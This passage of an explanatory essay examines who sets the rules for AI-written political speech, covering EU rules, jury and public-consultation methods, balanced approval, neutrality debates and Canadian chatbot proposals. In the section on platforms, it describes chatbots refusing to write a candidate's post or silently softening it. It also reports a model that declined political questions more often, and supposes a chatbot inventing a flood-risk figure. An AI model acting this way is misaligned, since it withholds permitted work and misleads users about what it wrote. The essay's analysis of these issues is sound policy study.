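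The act has separate rules for the most powerful general-purpose models. Companies can show they comply by following a code of practice. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it, and Meta has refused. The code lists four systemic risks: cyberattacks, loss of human control, help with chemical and biological weapons, and harmful manipulation. It describes harmful manipulation as strategically distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers.

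A company that signed has to estimate how much its model could increase the risk of mass manipulation, decide how much risk is acceptable, and explain its reasoning to the Commission. It would not have to check each campaign leaflet, and a single fearful or populist text would hardly matter. But the company has to choose its own tests, and if it counted every populist phrase as a sign of manipulation, it could train the model to avoid such phrases. The company's idea of a harmful style would then shape political speech across Europe without a vote in Brussels.

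A European candidate would also have more protection against a platform than against a chatbot. If a social media company removes her post, the Digital Services Act entitles her to complain to the company and then take the dispute to an independent body. The Act gives her no similar way to challenge a chatbot that refuses to write the post or writes a milder one without telling her.

### Who can be overruled?

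| Who decides | By what instrument | What appeal is there? |
|---|---|---|
| AI company | Published rules, training, usage policies and automatic checks such as the one that rejected El and Zou's job | Customers can ask the company to reconsider or can use another model. Voters have no appeal. |
| Business that builds a product on the model | Instructions to the model | Users can complain to the business or change products. |
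| Person who runs a downloaded model | Their own fine-tuning and instructions | Usually none, unless the resulting speech breaks a law. |
| US government as a customer | Contract terms under the July 2025 order | The company can dispute a contract decision. The public has no direct appeal. |
| FTC | Cases against deceptive practices, which its proposed statement would extend to hidden steering | The company can contest a case in court. |
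| US state legislatures | Laws such as California's on election deepfakes | Anyone the law affects can challenge it in court under the First Amendment. |
| National authorities in the EU | The Article 5 ban, with fines | The company can go to court, and anyone can file a complaint with the authority. |
| European Commission | Rules for the most powerful models, supported by the code of practice | The company can challenge a fine at the EU's Court of Justice. |
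| Oversight Board | Recommendations to AI companies | None is needed, because AI companies can ignore the recommendations. |

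## How could the line be drawn so that opponents accept it?

A company or government can impose a rule about political style without persuading anyone that the rule is fair. But a party that thinks its opponents are using the rule against it will probably try to abolish it, or rewrite it in its own favour after the next election. Some proposals try to avoid this by changing what judges look for, and others by changing who the judges are.

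### Judge the claim, not the tone

The simplest proposal is to ignore style and act only against falsehood, concealment, impersonation and threats. In the town voting on a flood wall, this rule would allow the accurate leaflet, however frightening its picture of water on the stairs. It would cover the leaflet that reported a 1 in 50 risk as 1 in 5, a leaflet secretly paid for by a construction company, and a threat to publish the names of households that refused to sign a petition. It would also cover the chatbot that calmly gives a false history of the river and that tests of emotional language miss.

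Both campaigns could accept such a rule more easily than a ban on appeals to fear, because they can look up the engineers' figure and neither has to give up its style of speaking.

Accurate facts can still mislead. Stray lists several ways to mislead with them, such as leaving out key facts or choosing unrepresentative examples, and observes that even very biased news outlets rarely lie outright. Suppose the campaign against the wall writes, "The river hasn't come over the wall in 40 years." That may be true, but it is weak evidence that the wall is safe, because at a yearly risk of 1 in 50 there is a 45 percent chance of going 40 years without a flood.

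A judge could treat what a message implies as one of its claims. If most readers would conclude from the leaflet that the town faces no real risk, the judge can compare that conclusion with the engineers' report. This would catch more deception but also bring back some of the disagreement, because the two campaigns may read the same sentence differently.

Rivals can also correct the impression themselves. The campaign for the wall, for example, can print a leaflet explaining the odds. That works for public messages but not for a private conversation with a chatbot. When an AI speaks for itself, a content rule would probably also need to require something more, such as giving the most important facts on the other side.

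### Measure style without punishing it

A company could also keep measuring style but stop penalising it. A candidate who asked for a speech might see a note that the draft blames an elite and leaves out the cost, and she could keep the draft or ask for another. The company could publish how often its model used populist framing when nobody had asked for it, before and after each update. This would reveal the kind of change El and Zou found, without treating it as a fault.

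Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, propose a similar "political nutrition label" for AI models. It would describe a model's leanings along several dimensions, possibly including how far the model favours or opposes the establishment. They leave open who should decide what goes on the label.

People may soon use a published measure for more than description. The Global Disinformation Index, for example, meant its ratings to steer advertising. A company under pressure over its "populism rate" could easily train its model to lower the number. To guard against this, it could promise not to use the measure in training and let outside auditors check. The wording matters too, because "manipulative" condemns a speech that "blames an elite" would only describe.

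### Experts, balanced panels and chosen juries

Someone has to judge whether a style should be penalized. Experts are the obvious choice for questions such as how large the flood risk is, but they have less authority on how much fear that risk deserves. Their doctorates also won't persuade a party that distrusts universities to accept their verdict.

A panel with equal numbers from each party would address the complaint about one-sided membership. The panel could also require a majority from each party before penalising a message, much as Community Notes requires agreement between people who usually disagree. But either party could then block penalties for its own deceptive messages.

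Judges with different politics may still share the same ideas about style. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026) used language models, chosen partly for their ideological diversity, to rate the neutrality of articles in two online encyclopedias. The instructions included a definition of neutrality that required "non-persuasive language" and an even tone. When the researchers removed the definition, 86 percent of the ratings in a sample stayed exactly the same. The models seem to apply most of its assumptions by default, so a panel of them might rate angry rhetoric unfavorably.

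*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) presents a way to make the choice of judges explicit. Its classifier learns to predict how each annotator would label a new text, whereas a standard classifier learns the majority's label. The user fills 12 jury seats, for example with five conservatives, five liberals and two independents. The program draws 100 juries that fit this description, averages the predicted ratings within each jury, and takes the median of the 100 averages.

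The researchers tested the method on toxic comments by asking 18 moderators of online communities to design juries. Sixteen of the designs were usable, and on average these juries reversed about 14 percent of a standard classifier's decisions. The reversals tended to involve comments the original annotators had disagreed about. The moderators gave non-white and non-binary jurors a far larger share of seats than those groups had in the original data. They didn't significantly change the shares of liberals and conservatives, so the experiment provides little evidence about what political balance would do.

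Whoever picks the jurors can influence the verdict, and a platform could blame the jury for a decision the platform made. Gordon and colleagues acknowledge both problems. They reply that ordinary classifiers also favour some people's views, but the choice of whose is hidden. They want companies to publish the make-up of their juries and let outsiders try different ones.

That makes the choice of jury visible but doesn't settle which jury opponents should accept. The program can also find the smallest change to a jury that would reverse its decision, which may help. If replacing one conservative with one liberal changes the verdict on a speech, the company has a good reason not to penalise the speech.

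The jurors are also only predictions, so they can't discuss a case. A panel of actual residents could change their minds after questioning the engineers about the flood wall.

### Asking the public to write the rules

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, let members of the public write rules for a language model. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports that the researchers recruited 1,002 American adults who matched the population by age, gender, income and region. They screened out people unfamiliar with generative AI.

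Participants used Polis, an online platform for finding agreement in large groups. They voted on short statements such as "The AI should not say racist or sexist things" and could add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, and hateful or irrelevant suggestions, which left 275 statements.

Polis sorted the participants into two opinion groups according to how they voted. The researchers then scored each statement with this formula:

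Group-aware consensus = share of group A that agrees × share of group B that agrees

If 95 percent of one group and 50 percent of the other agreed with a statement, it scored 0.475 and was excluded, even if a large majority agreed overall. The cut-off was about 0.723, so a statement with 90 percent support in one group and 80 percent in the other would have narrowly missed it. The researchers chose this cut-off because it produced 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own constitution at the time.

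The researchers trained one model on the public's rules and another on Anthropic's, keeping everything else the same. The two sets of rules shared about half their concepts, but the public's put more emphasis on objectivity, balance and accessibility for people with disabilities. The model trained on the public's rules showed less social bias in all nine categories tested and did about as well as the other in language and maths. The two models did not differ measurably in political leaning, though the public's model seems to have declined political questions more often.

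*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that this process is a kind of majority rule. The formula partly addresses this objection, since the larger opinion group couldn't outvote the smaller one. But it doesn't protect a minority that Polis has placed inside a larger group. The researchers also made many choices themselves, from writing 21 opening statements to merging and rewording the public's suggestions.

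The bigger problem for judging political style is that the rules are so general. They require the model to be "as unbiased and objective as possible" and to choose the "least threatening or aggressive" response. Neither rule settles whether a candidate may say that insiders closed the hospital to look after their own. Huang and colleagues recognise that people can agree on a principle but disagree about how to apply it, and they suggest asking participants to judge particular cases. A company could show people the plain, populist, fearful and simplified hospital messages and ask which ones its model should write on request.

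Companies can also consult the public about rules they have already written. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports that more than 1,000 people worldwide largely agreed with the company's Model Spec. OpenAI changed the document in response to some disagreements, but it made the final decisions itself.

### Equal approval from both sides

Stray proposes that on contested questions, an AI should give the answer that all sides approve of equally and as highly as possible. He would ask people whether an answer fairly includes their view among others, rather than whether they like it best.

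Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, turn this into a precise rule for two sides:

1. Measure each side's approval of every candidate answer.
2. Discard an answer if another one does at least as well with both sides and better with one of them. The answers that remain form what economists call the Pareto frontier.
3. From those, choose the answer with the smallest gap between the two sides' approval.

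The rule is meant for an AI's answers, but a company could also use it to choose a definition of "manipulative". The company would ask each party's supporters whether a definition was fair to both parties' campaigns. The figures below are invented.

| A message is manipulative if it... | Party A approval | Party B approval | Average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| arouses fear, anger or guilt | 48% | 44% | 46% | 4 points |
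| sets ordinary people against an elite | 88% | 45% | 66.5% | 43 points |
| makes a false claim, hides its source or threatens the listener | 66% | 61% | 63.5% | 5 points |

The rule selects the definition based on falsehood. Both parties prefer it to the one based on emotion, so the rule excludes the emotion definition even though it has the smallest gap. The definition based on attacks on an elite has the highest average, but only because Party A likes it so much, and its gap is much larger than that of the falsehood definition.

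Stray and colleagues tested the rule by having 7,434 Americans rate AI answers on 20 issues, including abortion and gun control. Participants stated their own position and did not know which model had written each answer. The researchers converted the ratings to a scale from 0 (strong disapproval) to 1 (strong approval), where 0.5 is neutral and 0.75 means "agree".

| Type of answer | Conservative side | Liberal side |
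|---|---|---|
| GPT, arguing the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| GPT, arguing the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| GPT, a paragraph for each side | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| GPT, usual answer | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Grok, usual answer | 0.60 | 0.61 |

The answer with a paragraph for each side satisfied the rule best on 60 percent of the issues. Grok's usual answers were just as even on average but less popular with both sides, and they never satisfied the rule best on any issue.

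Encouragingly, people approved of balanced answers only slightly less than answers that took their side. But their approval was mild, since a score of 0.68 is slightly short of "agree". Balanced answers also fared much worse on some issues than on others. On abortion, conservatives' approval was 26 percent lower for the balanced answer than for one that took their side. One participant rejected a balanced answer about school vouchers because there were "not two sides of this coin".

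The researchers also hope that equal approval can replace a definition of manipulation. They think no standard of fair persuasion is both widely accepted and usable everywhere, so they would rely on the two sides to police each other. People are likely to object to a weak version of their own argument and to a misleading version of their opponents'.

But people can object only to what they notice, and participants in the experiments on AI persuasion were poor at spotting false claims and manipulative cues. So an answer could win equal approval from both sides by misleading them equally well. Stray and colleagues expect their rule to favour accuracy but have not yet tested this.

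### Where equal approval breaks down

With more than two sides, the rule must also specify whether to favor a small gap between a definition's highest and lowest approval or a high approval from its least satisfied party. Suppose supporters of a third party give the emotion definition 20 percent approval, the elite definition 50 percent and the falsehood definition 30 percent. The falsehood definition has a smaller gap than the elite definition, 36 points compared with 43, but its lowest approval is also smaller, 30 percent compared with 45. Stray and colleagues consider both measures reasonable. The choice made little difference in their two-sided data, but it determines which definition wins in this example.

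The rule gives a small group as much weight as a large one, provided it counts as a side. One method suggested by Stray and colleagues guarantees a place to any like-minded group that makes up at least 1/k of the population, where k is the number of sides. Stray earlier estimated that three to five sides might be the practical limit. With five sides, a group needs at least 20 percent of the population to be guaranteed a place.

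Black Americans are about 14 percent of the US population, so they could be outvoted even if they all agreed. That would matter in defining aggressive language, because some raters in research by Sap and colleagues found harmless posts in African American English offensive.

Equal weight can also be unfair when one side has much more power. Stray and colleagues reply that equal weight helps small groups, which often have less power, and that opponents usually disagree about which side is the powerful one. They accept that unequal weights may sometimes be better.

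The hardest case is when one side is wrong on the facts. If half the town believed a rumour that the engineers had invented the flood risk, an answer both halves approved of might have to treat the rumour with respect. Stray would normally leave out arguments that the earth is flat, but would include them when the user believes it or when an important policy depends on it, in the hope that the better evidence wins.

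Stray and colleagues limited their experiment to questions of value, such as whether to tax carbon, and left out questions of fact, such as whether the climate is changing. Values and facts are hard to separate in politics. A company that puts accuracy first may also end up with a model that favours one side. *LLM Civic Discourse*, a primer on how AI discusses politics, cites research in which training models to be truthful made them lean left. For the flood wall, the company could state the engineers' estimate as fact and seek equal approval only on whether the wall is worth its cost.

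### Is neutrality possible at all?

Fisher and colleagues argue that no procedure can make an AI fully neutral. The centre is a political position too, so an answer halfway between two parties still takes a side. Refusing to answer tends to help whoever is already stronger. Even a commitment to civility favours some values over others. They add that nobody could confirm a rule was neutral, because its consequences are uncertain and its authors' motives are hidden.

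*Embracing Contradiction* (2025) cites the philosopher John Rawls's argument that neutrality of procedure, aim and effect can't all be achieved together. A ban on populist framing could apply the same test to everyone and not be meant to help any party, but it would still restrict challengers more than incumbents.

Fisher and colleagues conclude that developers should approximate neutrality, and they describe eight ways to do so, each with drawbacks. A model that refuses political questions treats all users alike but doesn't help any of them. Presenting every reasonable view is more useful, but the answers can become long and give weak arguments too much credit. Developers could also offer models with different leanings so that the market as a whole is balanced, though users might then use only the ones they agree with.

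Fisher and colleagues concede that a narrower kind of neutrality may be possible, in which the reasons for a rule don't assume that one way of life is better than another. A ban on impersonating election officials might qualify. Other critics reject neutrality as a goal. *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators* (2024) cites Chantal Mouffe, who wants political views to compete openly, and *Apolitical Intelligence?* (2023) warns that apparent neutrality can make dominant opinions look normal. Stray instead uses Mouffe to argue that a democracy has to treat even people with repugnant views as legitimate adversaries, so a shared answer should include them.

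The impossibility argument shows that a company can't prove its rules are neutral, but some rules can still be less partisan than others. A model that writes a rousing speech for one party and a briefing note for the other is less fair than one that writes rousing speeches for both, and people can see this without agreeing on what perfect neutrality would be.

### Let each user choose

Another way to avoid the disagreement is to let people set their own standards. *Apolitical Intelligence?* describes a scheme in which the law sets fixed limits, the company adds its own restrictions, and users adjust the rest. One voter could ask her assistant to warn her about appeals to fear while her neighbour turned the warnings off, so the two wouldn't have to agree on how much fear-based persuasion is acceptable.

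Fisher and colleagues note that a model matched to its user's politics may reinforce what she already believes. A user's settings also protect only that user. If a candidate turns off the warnings while drafting a speech, the voters who hear it had no say in that choice. They could ask their own AI assistants to check the speech, but many voters don't use one.

### Should an AI meet a stricter standard than a citizen?

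The table matches these options to the three ways an AI can be involved in political speech.

| Who is speaking | Rule that opponents might accept | What they would still dispute |
|---|---|---|
| A citizen, on a platform moderated by AI | Act only on falsehood, concealment, impersonation and threats | Whether a message's implications count as claims |
| A candidate, using a speech drafted by AI | Apply the same content rule, with notes on style that she can ignore | Whether cheap mass production justifies limits on volume or targeting |
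| An AI, in its own voice | Apply the content rule and seek equal approval on questions of value | Who counts as a side, and whether the company may take one |

A stricter standard is easiest to defend when the AI speaks for itself, because it has a very large number of conversations, all in private. Stray and colleagues add that people who disagree need some sources of information they all trust. But they don't want every AI to be neutral, and they accept that there are good arguments for AI designed for advocacy.

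Fisher and colleagues give several reasons for doubt. Companies have free speech rights, people tend to prefer models that reinforce their views, and efforts at neutrality can look like censorship. A company could partly address these doubts by giving balanced answers by default and letting users ask for the best case for one side.

A stricter standard is harder to defend for a speech the candidate will deliver herself, because a rival who can afford a human speechwriter would not face it.

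### A Canadian proposal for campaign chatbots

A campaign's own chatbot is a mixed case, because it talks to voters in its own words but on a party's behalf. In *Governing AI Persuasion* (2026), Lin proposes rules for such chatbots in Canada. He cites an experiment during the 2025 federal election in which one in 11 voters switched to Mark Carney after talking with a chatbot that supported him, and one in 13 switched to Pierre Poilievre after talking with one that supported him.

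Canadian law requires election advertisements to name whoever authorised them. But online material generally counts as advertising only if someone pays to place it, so a chatbot on a party's own website can escape the requirement. Lin makes five proposals:

1. Elections Canada, which runs federal elections, would treat a chatbot that promotes or opposes a candidate as a regulated partisan activity, like canvassing.
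2. If a campaign paid to put its chatbot on someone else's website or app, the chatbot would count as advertising.
3. Campaigns would report the cost of building and running their chatbots, and it would count towards their spending limits.
4. During elections and the regulated periods before them, a chatbot would have to keep telling users that it is an AI and who sponsors it. Sponsors would also keep a record of its instructions and of the claims it must not make, which officials could ask to see.
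5. A new law would require the notice about AI and sponsorship all year round.

The first three need only new guidance from Elections Canada, while the other two need legislation. None of the five mentions fear, populism or simple language, and all of them put the same duties on every party. A party could therefore accept them without changing how it talks.

Even a properly labelled chatbot can mislead people. Voters in the Canadian experiment knew the chatbot's aim, and some switched anyway. Fisher and colleagues also cite evidence that a biased model can influence people who know about its bias.

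Disclosure has the more limited purpose of telling voters whose chatbot they are talking to and giving investigators a record to examine. If a chatbot told residents that the yearly flood risk was 1 in 5, investigators could check the record to see whether the campaign had supplied that figure or the model had made it up. They would not need to decide how frightening the conversation had been.
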